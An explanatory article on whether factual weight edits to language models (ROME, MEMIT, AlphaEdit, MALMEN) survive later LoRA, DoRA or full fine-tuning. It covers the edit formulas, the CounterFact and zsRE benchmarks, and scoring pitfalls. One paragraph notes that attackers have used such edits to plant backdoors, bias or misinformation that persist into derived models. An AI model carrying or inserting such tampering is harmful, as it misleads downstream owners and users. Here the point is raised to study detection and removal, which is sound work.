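# Do factual edits to a language model's weights survive later fine-tuning?

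## What is a factual weight edit, and why would later fine-tuning matter to it?

A factual weight edit, or knowledge edit, is a change to a trained language model's weights that gives the model a new answer to one question and should leave its other answers alone. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. What a model can state about the world depends on these numbers, and some of it goes out of date. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model from 2019 that still ranks Theresa May above Boris Johnson as prime minister of the United Kingdom. Retraining a large model from scratch would correct the error but is very expensive, while an edit changes a few matrices of weights and can take seconds.

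Developers usually fine-tune a model, which means they train it further on data chosen for some purpose, such as following instructions or classifying film reviews. In *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Wen and Zhang (2025) give the example of an edit that changes a model's answer for the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 from Microsoft to Apple. They then fine-tune the edited model on data that doesn't contain the edit's subject, relation or object. The model may lose the new answer even though nothing in this data contradicts it.

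### Facts, keys and values

Editing methods treat a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object. In "The Space Needle is located in the city of Seattle", the subject is the Space Needle, the relation is "is located in the city of" and the object is Seattle. The subject and relation together form a prompt, and the object is the continuation the model should give. An edit keeps the subject and relation but replaces the object with a new one, o∗, such as Paris.

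The models in question are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector for each token, the hidden state, up through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the hidden state the output of an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a feed-forward network, which works on one token at a time. The feed-forward network multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix, W. If k is the vector that enters W and v the vector that leaves it, then

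v = Wk.

Here k is the key, v is the value, and W acts as a store that returns a value for each key. If the columns of a matrix K are many keys and the columns of V are their values, the best W minimizes the squared error ‖WK − V‖². All the facts share the same entries of W instead of having separate slots, so changing W for one key will usually alter what it returns for others.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for where a model retrieves facts of this kind. They ran 1,000 factual prompts through GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, then ran them again with random noise added to the subject's tokens. The noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.47%. In further runs, they kept the noise but restored one hidden state to its value from the run without noise. Restoring the state at layer 15, at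 the last token of the subject's name, raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points on average. When they restored only feed-forward outputs around that place, the gain peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. They inferred that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network retrieve properties of the subject when the model processes the last token of its name.

Researchers disagree about how much such tracing helps in choosing a layer to edit. *Massive Editing for Large Language Model via Meta Learning* (Tan, Zhang and Fu, 2023) cites later work by Hase and colleagues in which it gave little guidance. But the editing algebra requires only a layer whose output can influence the answer, even if the tracing is wrong.

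### ROME: one fact, one matrix

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues built on this picture, changes the matrix W of a single layer, layer 18 in their work on GPT-2 XL. ROME first computes the key k∗, which has to represent the subject in any context. It runs the model on the subject's name preceded by different short random openings, then averages the vectors that enter W at the name's last token. Without the openings, the method's overall score fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

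Next comes the value v∗, the vector that W ought to return for that key. No weights change at this stage. ROME replaces the feed-forward output at the subject's last token with a trial vector z, and uses gradient descent to adjust z until the rest of the network answers o∗. The quantity it minimises is

average of −log P(o∗ | opening + prompt) + KL divergence on "{subject} is a".

The left-hand term rewards the new answer. The KL divergence measures how much the edit changes the model's predictions for a prompt about what kind of thing the subject is. After the edit, the model should place the Space Needle in Paris but still describe it as a tower.

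What remains is to write the pair (k∗, v∗) into W. Suppose that pretraining left W as the best least-squares store for the old keys K and values V. Setting the derivative of the squared error to zero gives

W KKᵀ = VKᵀ.

The edited matrix Ŵ should also keep the error on the old pairs as small as it can, but under the condition that Ŵk∗ = v∗ exactly. A vector Λ of Lagrange multipliers attaches the condition to the error:

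½‖ŴK − V‖² − Λᵀ(Ŵk∗ − v∗).

Setting the derivative of this expression to zero gives

Ŵ KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk∗ᵀ.

Now subtract the equation for W from the equation for Ŵ, and write C for KKᵀ, the (uncentred) covariance of the keys:

(Ŵ − W)C = Λk∗ᵀ, and therefore Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ.

The condition Ŵk∗ = v∗ then fixes Λ:

Λ = (v∗ − Wk∗) / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗).

The numerator is the difference between the target value and the value W currently returns. The change to W is one column multiplied by one row, which is what "rank-one" means. The keys stored during pretraining are unknown, so ROME estimates C from 100,000 keys collected by running Wikipedia text through the model. Only the relative sizes of C's entries matter, because any constant factor cancels out of the update.

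An example with two-dimensional keys shows what C does. Let k∗ be (1, 1), and let ordinary text use the first dimension four times as heavily as the second, so that C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For any other key k, the formula shifts the output by the fraction k∗ᵀC⁻¹k / k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗ of the full change. The output for the key (1, 0) shifts by 20% of the full change, and the output for (0, 1) shifts by 80%. Without C, each would shift by half. ROME thus makes the edit mostly along dimensions that ordinary text uses little, where it affects few other facts. By the same formula, the edit works in full only while the layers below W still produce k∗ for the subject, and fine-tuning can change those layers.

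In GPT-2 XL, the method inserted nearly every false fact that Meng and colleagues tried, and the model also favoured the new answer for 96.4% of rewordings. The method edits one fact at a time and in only one direction. For example, editing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change what the model says when asked for Seattle's iconic landmark.

### MEMIT and AlphaEdit: many facts at once

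ROME does not scale to many successive edits. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) used it to make 10,000 edits, one after another, to GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. Afterwards, the model gave the desired answer to only 21.0% of the edited prompts, compared with 96.7% when they used their own method, MEMIT.

MEMIT writes a whole batch of facts in one calculation. Let K₁ hold the new keys and M₁ the values wanted for them, and let R = M₁ − WK₁ be the gap between those values and what W returns now. MEMIT looks for the change Δ that keeps the summed squared error over old and new pairs as small as possible. The same subtraction of normal equations as in ROME yields

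Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

C₀ is again a covariance of old keys, this time multiplied by a weight λ, typically 15,000, that sets how much the old facts count against the new ones. Here the constant does affect the edit. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME imposes the new value as an exact constraint, whereas MEMIT fits it by least squares. Because MEMIT fits thousands of edits together this way, each one may fall somewhat short of its target value.

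The method also divides the work among several layers, because earlier research had found that smaller changes to the weights make for more robust edits. In GPT-J it uses layers 3 to 8. MEMIT first finds, for each fact, the hidden state z at layer 8 that would produce the new answer. It then goes up from layer 3, and at each layer l it writes the share

(z − h) / (8 − l + 1)

of the gap that still remains between z and the current hidden state h at layer 8. Layer 3 takes a sixth of the gap, layer 4 a fifth of what is left, and layer 8 all the rest. After each step MEMIT runs the model again, since a change to one layer alters the keys that reach the layers above.

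AlphaEdit keeps most of this and changes how the old facts get their protection. In MEMIT, old and new facts compete inside one error term. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, instead confine the change to directions that the stored facts do not use. They estimate the stored keys K₀ from 100,000 facts drawn from Wikipedia, decompose K₀K₀ᵀ into its eigenvectors, and keep only those with an eigenvalue near zero. These are directions in which the stored keys have next to no component. With the retained eigenvectors as the columns of Û, the matrix P = ÛÛᵀ projects any vector onto those directions. For a stored key k the projection Pk is zero, and so

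(W + ΔP)k = Wk,

whatever Δ may be. The update that follows is

ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹,

where Kₚ holds the keys of any earlier edits and I, the identity matrix, comes from a penalty on large changes. The guarantee is approximate in practice, since real eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero and the method counts anything up to 0.01 as if it were. It still makes a large difference. After 2,000 successive edits to Llama 3 with eight billion weights, AlphaEdit had 98.90% of its CounterFact edits in place and MEMIT 65.65%.

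ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit are called locate-then-edit methods. In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) describe them as an unusual form of fine-tuning in two steps, in which gradient descent finds a target vector and a closed formula then writes it into the weights. They also found that the gradient step overshoots. GPT-2 XL gives its own pretrained facts an average probability of 39%, but gives 98% to facts inserted by AlphaEdit and 65% to those inserted by MEMIT. These probabilities are measured straight after the edit, so they don't show whether edits would survive later training better than ordinary facts. None of the objectives above contains a term for what later training may do to W or to the layers around it.

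### The other editors

Studies of fine-tuned edits also test some methods that work differently. The plainest is to train a single layer on the new fact by gradient descent while the rest of the model stays frozen. Meng and colleagues used this as a baseline for ROME, with training confined to the matrix W of one layer. It inserted the new facts without fail, but it spilled over: success on similar facts that should have stayed the same fell from 78.1% to 40.4% in GPT-2 XL. MEND, the method of Mitchell and colleagues, trains small auxiliary networks in advance to do the editing. For one token, the gradient of a matrix is the product of a column δ and a row uᵀ, so the auxiliary network can take in the two vectors δ and u, return improved versions of both, and use the product of those as the change to the matrix. Its training rewards the right answer on rewordings and penalises any shift on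 unrelated prompts. MALMEN, from Tan and colleagues, also relies on a trained network but combines many edits better. MEND adds up the changes for separate facts, and these can cancel each other out. MALMEN looks for the one change S that has nearly the same effect on every key as that key's own change would have had:

S = DUᵀ(UUᵀ + λI)⁻¹,

with the keys in U and the desired shifts in value in D. The resemblance to MEMIT is plain.

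*A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (2023) notes that MEND depends closely on the weights it was trained with and loses its ability to edit as the model's weights diverge from them. This limitation concerns new edits to a changed model, so it does not show whether existing edits will last.

### Two test sets

Most experiments draw their edits from CounterFact or zsRE. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact alongside ROME. It has 21,919 records, and each specifies a false statement to write into the model. One record changes the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow, using the prompt "The headquarters of Gazi University is in". It also includes two rewordings of that prompt, such as "Gazi University is headquartered in". Another ten prompts are about neighbours, such as the Turkish Red Crescent, for which the answer should remain Ankara.

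zsRE (Zero-Shot Relation Extraction) consists of questions with true answers. A sample record asks in what year the Panzer 58, a Swiss tank, was commissioned, and the desired answer is 1958. With it come a rewording of the question and one unrelated question, about the end of the Wave Hill walk-off, an Australian strike, which ought to keep its answer.

A CounterFact edit has to replace a correct answer, which the model has often learned from a lot of text. With zsRE, there may be no firm answer to replace, although an unedited GPT-2 XL already gets 22.2% of the questions right. In the usual tests, a CounterFact edit succeeds if the new object becomes more probable than the old one, while a zsRE edit succeeds only if the new object is the model's top choice.

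### What fine-tuning does to the weights

Full fine-tuning updates every weight. In the notation of Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, training starts from the existing weights Φ₀ and ends at

Φ₀ + ΔΦ,

where ΔΦ is whatever change gradient descent finds to make the new training text more probable. If an editor has already altered Φ₀, the edit is simply part of the starting point. ΔΦ has as many entries as the model has weights, so that each fine-tuned version needs as much storage as the original.

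LoRA (Low-Rank Adaptation) avoids this expense. It freezes each chosen matrix W₀ and learns an addition to it in the form of a product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

B has r columns and A has r rows, where r is a small number such as 4, and α is a fixed scaling constant. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged model. A square matrix in GPT-3, with 12,288 rows and columns, holds about 151 million numbers, while B and A with r = 4 hold under 100,000 between them. Hu and colleagues applied the method only to attention matrices and left the feed-forward ones frozen. When LoRA is applied this way to an edited model, it doesn't change the matrix that carries the edit, though it can still change the vectors that reach that matrix. An operator can also subtract BA to recover the edited model.

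DoRA (Weight-Decomposed Low-Rank Adaptation) is a variant from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DoRA*. They compared how LoRA and full fine-tuning move a matrix, treating the length and the direction of each column separately. Under LoRA, large changes in length went with large changes in direction. Full fine-tuning showed a more varied pattern, in which a column could turn a good deal and change little in length, or the reverse. DoRA gives the low-rank method the same freedom:

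W′ = m (W₀ + BA) / ‖W₀ + BA‖.

The division scales each column to length one, and the vector m, which is also trainable, then sets each column's new length. At the start of training, m holds the original lengths, so W′ equals W₀. If the matrix contains an edit, DoRA can stretch or shrink the edited columns themselves, even though W₀ stays frozen in the formula.

### Why the durability of edits matters

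Anyone who has corrected a model will want the correction to survive later fine-tuning. Wen and Zhang compare language models to other software, which needs regular updates to stay useful. Meng and colleagues had everyday updates in mind for MEMIT, such as breaking news for a search model or a company's facts about its own products. Many such models are then trained further. A developer can keep one shared model and train a small LoRA addition for each task or client, so a single edit to the shared model would in principle reach every version. If fine-tuning erases the edit, someone has to repeat it in each version, and editing loses much of its cost advantage.

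People who build on a shared model may have the opposite worry, that edits will survive, because they do not always know what its previous owners did to it. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, cite research in which attackers used edits to plant backdoors, bias a model, or spread misinformation through it. The inventors of ROME had warned of malicious use in 2022. If edits persist, every model derived from a tampered one inherits the tampering, and its new owner has little reason to look for it. Such users would welcome fine-tuning that erases edits, so Cheng and colleagues study it both as a way to remove malicious edits and as a threat to good corrections.

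Later edits can also erase an edit, and research on editing has given this problem much more attention than later fine-tuning. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports a test that applied CounterFact edits to GPT-J one at a time. As the edits accumulated, the model forgot facts from earlier ones, almost three times as many with ROME as with MEMIT. Gupta and colleagues trace part of the damage to growth in the edited matrices. After 10,000 edits to the eight-billion-weight Llama 3, the matrices' overall size was more than ten times the original under MEMIT and about twice the original under AlphaEdit.

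Repeated editing of this kind is more controlled than fine-tuning. A later edit uses the same procedure as an earlier one, so an editor who has kept the keys from earlier edits can protect those edits, as AlphaEdit does with the term KₚKₚᵀ. Fine-tuning minimizes a loss on data about something else and may change every weight in the network, and the person running it often has no list of edits to protect.

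## How is the survival of an edit measured?

Researchers measure whether edits survive by testing an edited model on its edited facts before and after fine-tuning. The result depends on what counts as a correct answer and on how an unedited model would have scored on the same questions, because that score can be surprisingly high.

### Efficacy, paraphrase and neighbourhood success

Studies usually measure survival with three scores from research on editing. Efficacy success uses the prompt that made the edit, paraphrase success uses rewordings of that prompt, and neighbourhood success (or specificity) uses prompts about other facts that should have stayed the same.

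The CounterFact rule compares the new object o∗ with the old object o:

P(o∗ | prompt) > P(o | prompt).

An edit passes if the model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one, and efficacy is the share of edits that pass. The Gazi University edit passes if Glasgow is more probable than Ankara, even if the model's top answer is Istanbul. Because names can span several tokens, *Moir* (2026) compares the average probability per token. Paraphrase success applies the same rule to the rewordings. Neighbourhood success reverses it, because the old object should remain more probable in those prompts.

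zsRE needs its top-answer rule because the records contain no old answer to compare with, as *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) notes:

o∗ = argmax P(o | prompt).

Studies differ on what counts as an unchanged answer to an unrelated zsRE prompt. *MetaKE* (2026) requires the edited model to give the same top answer as before the edit, so an unedited model would score 100% by definition. *Quantifying Edits Decay in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the earlier version of *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, reports 28.35% for an unedited GPT-J, so it must compare the model's answers with the dataset's reference answers instead.

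In practice, the zsRE rule often gives partial credit. Testers commonly use teacher forcing, feeding the model the correct answer one token at a time and checking at each position whether its top choice is the right next token. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". Once a model has been given "Massachusetts", it will probably continue with "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was. It can therefore miss "Massachusetts", the only token that required knowledge, and still get most of the marks.

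The zsRE results of Cheng and colleagues appear to include partial credit of this kind. For 100 edits, they report an efficacy of 99.07% in GPT-J and 86.03% in Llama 2 (seven billion weights). If each edit were scored only as a pass or a fail, these percentages would be whole numbers, as all their efficacy scores for 100 CounterFact edits are.

*Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) combines the three scores using their harmonic mean, which is low if any of them is low. For measuring survival, it is better to report them separately, because they can move in opposite directions. After 10,000 AlphaEdit edits from CounterFact to GPT-2 XL, LoRA fine-tuning cut efficacy from 92.94% to 53.91% but raised neighbourhood success from 64.68% to 71.81%, presumably because the edits' side effects faded along with the edits.

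### The retention rate

Wen and Zhang use a stricter test. They give the model the edit's prompt and have it generate its most probable token at each step until it produces one that isn't a stop word such as "the". The edit counts as retained if that token matches the target, and the retention rate is the share of prompts where it does.

This rule and CounterFact's can give different results for the same model. At one point during fine-tuning in the Windows Mobile example, Intel had become the most probable answer and Apple, the edited answer, had fallen to third, with Microsoft below it. The edit had failed by the retention rule but survived by CounterFact's, because Apple was still more probable than Microsoft.

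The retention rate also measures survival directly, with no correction needed for edits that failed initially or for new answers the model would have given without editing. Wen and Zhang edited only facts that the model already knew well, where the true answer's probability exceeded that of the next most likely token by at least 0.1. An unedited model would therefore always name the old object and score zero on the new one. They also continued each edit until its loss fell below a threshold, so every edit had succeeded before fine-tuning began.

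The test checks only one token, so an answer of "New Zealand" could pass for "New York". It also uses only the edit's own prompt, not rewordings of it. Each model had only 50 edits, so a single edit shifts the result by two percentage points.

### Four models and a floor

A sound test needs four models, and Cheng and colleagues built all of them:

- the untouched model
- a model that is only edited
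- a model that is only fine-tuned
- a model that is edited and then fine-tuned.

Comparing the untouched model with the edited one shows the effect of editing alone, which can be large. In Wen and Zhang's experiments, retention of facts from pretraining fell from 100% to about 80% before any fine-tuning. The drop in score from the edited model to the edited and fine-tuned one is the apparent loss of edits. Interpreting this drop requires the model that is only fine-tuned, because its score is the floor, which is what a fine-tuned model scores without any edit.

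Cheng and colleagues discuss their fine-tuned-only models mainly as a check that fine-tuning worked, but their full tables also list the models' scores on the edit tests. Consider Llama 2 with 1,000 AlphaEdit edits from zsRE. Its efficacy was 93.23% after editing and 50.45% after LoRA fine-tuning. Dividing one by the other gives a raw survival of

50.45 / 93.23 = 54%.

But Llama 2 scored 45.61% without any edits and 46.92% after LoRA fine-tuning alone. Editing had raised the score by 47.62 points, and after fine-tuning only 3.53 points of this advantage remained:

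(50.45 − 46.92) / (93.23 − 45.61) = 7%.

The score of an unedited model therefore accounted for most of the apparent survival. The table shows this case alongside two others from the same study.

| Model, edits and fine-tuning | Edited model, before → after fine-tuning | Unedited model, before → after fine-tuning | Raw survival | Survival above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 1,000 AlphaEdit edits, zsRE, LoRA | 93.23 → 50.45 | 45.61 → 46.92 | 54% | 7% |
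| GPT-J, 10,000 AlphaEdit edits, zsRE, LoRA | 89.81 → 49.97 | 23.47 → 23.42 | 56% | 40% |
| Llama 2, 100 AlphaEdit edits, CounterFact, full fine-tuning | 100.00 → 48.00 | 11.37 → 45.00 | 48% | 3% |

The two zsRE cases have nearly the same raw survival, but GPT-J kept far more of what editing had added. In the CounterFact case, full fine-tuning raised the unedited model's score from 11.37% to 45.00%, although nobody had inserted the false facts. A model that no longer distinguishes the old object from the new one will rank the new one higher about half the time. This may explain the rise, and it is consistent with the fall in the same unedited model's neighbourhood success from 91.36% to 50.00%. An efficacy near 50% on CounterFact may therefore mean that almost nothing is left of the edits.

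The correction is an estimate. In the Llama 2 case with LoRA, an error of one or two points in either score after fine-tuning would change the 7% considerably. The tables give only one unedited score per dataset and fine-tuning method, not one for each set of edited facts, so the edited and unedited models may not have been tested on exactly the same questions. The three zsRE scores for unedited Llama 2 after full fine-tuning (22.67, 23.50 and 25.93) are identical to those for GPT-J, which suggests a copying error.

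An unedited model can get 45% of the zsRE questions right partly because zsRE's answers are true and the model knows some of them. Teacher forcing seems to account for much of the rest. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, tested an unedited Llama 3 on 1,000 zsRE questions. It scored 45.74% with teacher forcing but only 18.10% when it had to write the whole answer itself and match the reference exactly.

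But exact matching is too strict, because it marks "MIT" wrong when the reference gives the full name. When another language model judged the answers, the score was 34.00%. Liu and colleagues found more direct evidence of the problem with teacher forcing, using zsRE's questions about unrelated facts. They had a language model judge whether Llama 3's own answers agreed with the references, and about a third did. Under teacher forcing, Llama 3 matched 40.6% of the answer tokens on the questions where its own answer had agreed and 37.6% on the rest, so the score hardly depended on whether the model could answer correctly.

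### Four outcomes and the flip ratio

Averages before and after fine-tuning do not show what happened to individual edits. Cheng and colleagues distinguish four outcomes:

| | Passes after fine-tuning | Fails after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes before** | stable | erased |
| **Fails before** | emergent | impossible |

Write s, e and m for the stable, erased and emergent edits as shares of all edits. Efficacy is s + e before fine-tuning and s + m after it, so the net decline is

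(s + e) − (s + m) = e − m.

Emergent edits, which fail at first but pass after fine-tuning, make the drop in efficacy smaller than the share of edits lost. Suppose 90 of 100 edits succeed, then fine-tuning erases 30 of them and 5 of the 10 failed edits begin to pass. Efficacy falls 25 points, from 90% to 65%, although fine-tuning erased 30 edits.

The Edit Flip Ratio is meant to count the losses directly. It is the share of initially successful edits that fail after fine-tuning:

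EFR = e / (s + e).

In the example, the flip ratio is 30/90, or 33%, and edit survival is the remaining 67%. Since m cannot be negative, e is at least as large as the net decline, so the flip ratio cannot be lower than the relative decline in efficacy, here 25/90, or 28%. The flip ratio also has an upper limit, because the erased edits cannot outnumber all the edits that fail after fine-tuning.

Many of the reported flip ratios fall outside these limits. For GPT-J with 10,000 AlphaEdit edits from zsRE, LoRA fine-tuning lowered efficacy from 89.81% to 49.97%, a relative fall of 44%. At least 44% of the successful edits must therefore have flipped, but the reported flip ratio is 25.27%. With DoRA, efficacy fell further, to 23.64%, but the reported flip ratio is zero. For GPT-J on zsRE, 17 of the 18 reported flip ratios are below the lower limit.

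Some CounterFact results have the opposite error, with a reported ratio that is too high. After 1,000 MEMIT edits and LoRA fine-tuning, efficacy was 99%, so at most 1% of edits could have flipped, but the reported ratio is 8.12%.

Cheng and colleagues define the flip ratio inconsistently. In their text, they divide the number of flips by the number of successful edits, but in their formula they divide by the number of all edits. Their reported figures match the text. For 1,000 zsRE edits, the ratios include 5.51%, 5.71% and 7.01%. Dividing by 1,000 would give percentages with at most one decimal place, but 55, 57 and 70 flips out of 998 successful edits give these values to two decimal places. Dividing by all edits would not resolve the conflict, since the flip ratio in the LoRA example would still have to be at least 39.84%.

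The zsRE results more likely arise because the two scores use different pass rules. Under the flip formula, an edit passes on both datasets if the new target is more probable than the original one, whereas zsRE efficacy depends on the model's top choice. If the new target drops from first to second place but stays more probable than the original answer, efficacy falls but no flip is counted.

This does not explain the CounterFact results, where both scores should use the same comparison. The MEMIT ratios, 8.12% with LoRA and 6.82% with DoRA, are consistent with 997 successful edits, but the efficacy table reports that all 1,000 succeeded. The flips may have been counted in a separate run or under an undocumented rule. The 2026 version of the paper still reports both the 25.27% and the fall of 39.84 points. Cheng and colleagues conclude that changes in efficacy can be used in place of flips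 because the two show similar trends, but the DoRA result with the largest fall and no flips is an exception. Until someone resolves the conflict, efficacy measured against the floor is the safer measure to use for their data.

Even correct counts of the four outcomes would need to be compared with results from a model that was fine-tuned but not edited. An emergent edit may reflect a fact the model learned from fine-tuning, or a lucky guess. An edit may also be counted as stable when the model would have answered the question correctly without it.

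### How reliable are edit scores in general?

A model can score well straight after editing and still fail to give the new fact when someone uses it. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) edited models to correct questions they had answered wrongly, then compared the usual editing test with a more realistic one in *The Mirage of Model Editing*. Each edit started from a fresh copy of the model, so edits could not interfere with each other. On the realistic test, Llama 2 gave the new answer to 38.5% of the questions on average across six methods, while the usual test gives scores of about 96%.

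The same researchers then looked for the cause by changing one part of the test at a time, with 3,000 edits to Llama 3. The scores for MEMIT fell at every step:

| Test condition, each added to those above | MEMIT score |
|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 96.5% |
| Task instructions precede the question | 90.7% |
| The model continues from its own tokens, without teacher forcing | 78.6% |
| A language model judges the answer, instead of a count of matching tokens | 70.4% |
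| The model decides when to stop, instead of being cut off at the correct answer's length | 52.9% |

The last change lowered scores the most. Edited models often began with the right answer but then kept writing, sometimes repeating the answer and sometimes adding something false. Such a model has in some sense learned the new answer, but it would be of little use to someone who asked the question.

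In a realistic test, fine-tuning can raise a model's score even if the edit has weakened, because it can teach the model to follow instructions or to stop after a short answer. The fine-tuned-only model helps here too, since it shows how much this change in style adds to the score.

Gu and colleagues doubt that a correct answer proves the edit replaced the old fact. They gave edited models multiple-choice questions with both the original and the edited answer among the options. The unedited Llama 3 chose the edited answer 33.7% of the time, and AlphaEdit raised this to 79.4%. RLEdit, an editor based on reinforcement learning, raised it to only 41.9%, although the model gave the full edited answer to 72.5% of the questions when it wrote freely. Gu and colleagues call this "surface compliance" and infer that the old memory is still in place. The test doesn't quite establish that, because choosing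 between options is another behaviour that an edit may or may not affect. But it does show that an edit can pass one reasonable test and fail another even before fine-tuning.

Neighbourhood scores have a different weakness. They barely respond to large changes in the model. Liu and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 with MEMIT and varied λ, the weight that protects old facts, from 150 to 1.5 million. The usual neighbourhood score stayed between 87.1% and 89.7%, while the share of neighbouring prompts on which the model kept its original top token rose from 74.1% to 95.4%. A neighbourhood score that holds steady through fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that the model's other answers have stayed the same.

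## Are edited facts more fragile than facts learned in pretraining?

Facts written by ROME are much more fragile than facts that a model learned in pretraining and knows well, and facts written by single-layer training are probably more fragile too. But facts taught by ordinary fine-tuning also fade, so much of the fragility seems to come from being added recently, whatever the method. The most direct evidence on edits comes from Wen and Zhang, who compared how edited and pretrained facts held up under the same training.

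### Edited and pretrained facts side by side

For each model, Wen and Zhang drew two sets of facts from CounterFact, 50 to edit and 100 to leave unedited for comparison. Both sets passed the same filter for the model's confidence in the true answer. Llama 3 initially gave the true answers an average probability of 46.7% in the set for editing and 47.3% in the comparison set, so both sets were about equally well learned. The sets shared no subject, relation or object.

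Wen and Zhang used ROME, MALMEN and single-layer fine-tuning to write one fact at a time into a fresh copy of the model, making 50 edited copies per method. They then trained the GPT-2 XL copies further on web text, true statements from CounterFact, film-review classification or instruction following, and the Llama 3 copies on instruction following alone. They removed any training text that contained a content word from the prompts or true answers of either set, so the further training was unlikely to reinforce a pretrained fact.

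They also stopped training at a fixed result instead of after a fixed number of steps. For Llama 3, training ended once the loss on a sample of 1,000 instruction examples fell below 1.0. Copies edited by different methods had then learned about the same amount from the new data, although some may have needed more steps to get there. Llama 3 retained these shares of the facts:

| Editor | Edited facts retained | Pretrained facts retained |
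|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.4% | 82.4% |
| Single-layer fine-tuning | 63.4% | 83.1% |
| MALMEN | 81.5% | 81.7% |

Results for GPT-2 XL were similar. In three of the four kinds of training, MALMEN's edits lasted about as well as pretrained facts, while ROME's and MEMIT's edits did worst. In the fourth, training on other CounterFact statements, ROME's edits lasted best. MEMIT retained fewer edits than ROME, which Wen and Zhang attribute to MEMIT writing ten facts into each copy of the model instead of one.

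### How far the comparison can be trusted

These gaps are imprecise because only 50 edited facts were tested. If each fact counts as an independent trial, the 95% interval is roughly 30 to 60 points for ROME's 45-point gap and roughly 4 to 35 points for single-layer fine-tuning's 20-point gap. MALMEN's measured gap is close to zero, but the true gap could be up to about 13 points in either direction. Pass-or-fail scores on 50 facts should also be multiples of 2%, and none of the rates for edited facts is, so they may be averages over several runs.

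The comparison favored the pretrained facts, because editing had already cut their retention to about 80% and the later training hardly lowered it further. In unedited copies of GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning alone brought retention down to about the same level. Plausibly, about a fifth of the facts were held so weakly that any disturbance would erase them, and editing had erased them before the later training began.

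If so, it is fairer to measure the losses of both kinds of fact from 100%. The losses in Llama 3 are then about 18 points for pretrained facts, 63 for ROME's edits and 37 for single-layer edits, so a clear difference remains. MALMEN's edits lost 18.5 points and look as durable as pretrained facts. They look less durable than pretrained facts if only losses after editing count, because MALMEN's edits still lost 18.5 points while the pretrained facts lost almost nothing. Wen and Zhang warn that the matching final rates do not make the two kinds of knowledge the same.

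The early drop is strange because changing one fact should barely affect a hundred others that share no subject, relation or object with it. Yet the drop was about the same for every editor. Some of it may come from how the test scores answers.

MALMEN's good result is also hard to attribute to any one feature of the method. In Llama 3, MALMEN changed six layers at the end of the network (27 to 32 of 32), whereas ROME changed only layer 6 and single-layer fine-tuning changed only layer 1. MALMEN also used an auxiliary network trained to make edits that hold for rewordings. Any of these differences could explain the result, but a trained auxiliary network does not guarantee durability. MEND uses one too, and Cheng and colleagues found in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025), another version of their study, that fine-tuning also removes MEND's edits, and removes a larger share of them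 when there are more.

Another difference is that the edits were false and the pretrained facts were true. A model's other knowledge may support a true answer and work against a false one. To separate this effect from the effect of editing, an experiment would have to include edits that insert true facts the model did not know.

### Why a probability of 99% does not protect an edit

The edited facts faded more even though they started with much higher probabilities. Just after a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer an average probability above 99%, compared with about 60% for the answers to pretrained facts. The log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), are 4.6 at 99% and 0.4 at 60%, so fine-tuning has to lower them much further for an edited answer before the alternatives together become more likely.

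But the 99% mainly reflects how long the editor kept optimising. Wen and Zhang ran single-layer fine-tuning until its loss, −log p, fell to 0.01, and this corresponds to a probability of

p = e^(−0.01) ≈ 99%.

*Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing* argues that training on one edit until it converges, before moving on to the next, over-optimises each edit and makes edits interfere with one another. Wen and Zhang made each single-layer edit in a separate copy of the model, so their edits could not interfere with one another, but they did train each one to convergence.

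Training on ordinary text doesn't raise a fact's probability as high as editing does, partly because a sentence can continue in several reasonable ways. After "Windows Mobile 6.5 was developed by", the unedited GPT-2 XL gave "Microsoft" a probability of 26% and "the" 11%. A model can therefore have learned a fact firmly and still give it only a moderate probability. Probability also depends on the current weights, and two models that give a fact the same probability can react very differently when their weights change.

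*Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (Sheikh, 2026) shows this under better control, in a study of mathematical reasoning. Sheikh trained copies of a Qwen model with nine billion weights on the model's own correct solutions, using the same number of updates for each copy. One copy saw 579 solutions about eight times each, and another saw 4,480 solutions once. Both then solved about 95% of the test problems. After one epoch (a single pass through the data) of unrelated instruction tuning, the copy trained on repeated solutions fell to 86.0%, while the other scored 94.8%. A third copy, trained on the same 579 problems but with a new solution each time, scored 95.0% after the same tuning. Repeating the same solutions had made the model more fragile, which was not visible in its score before the instruction tuning.

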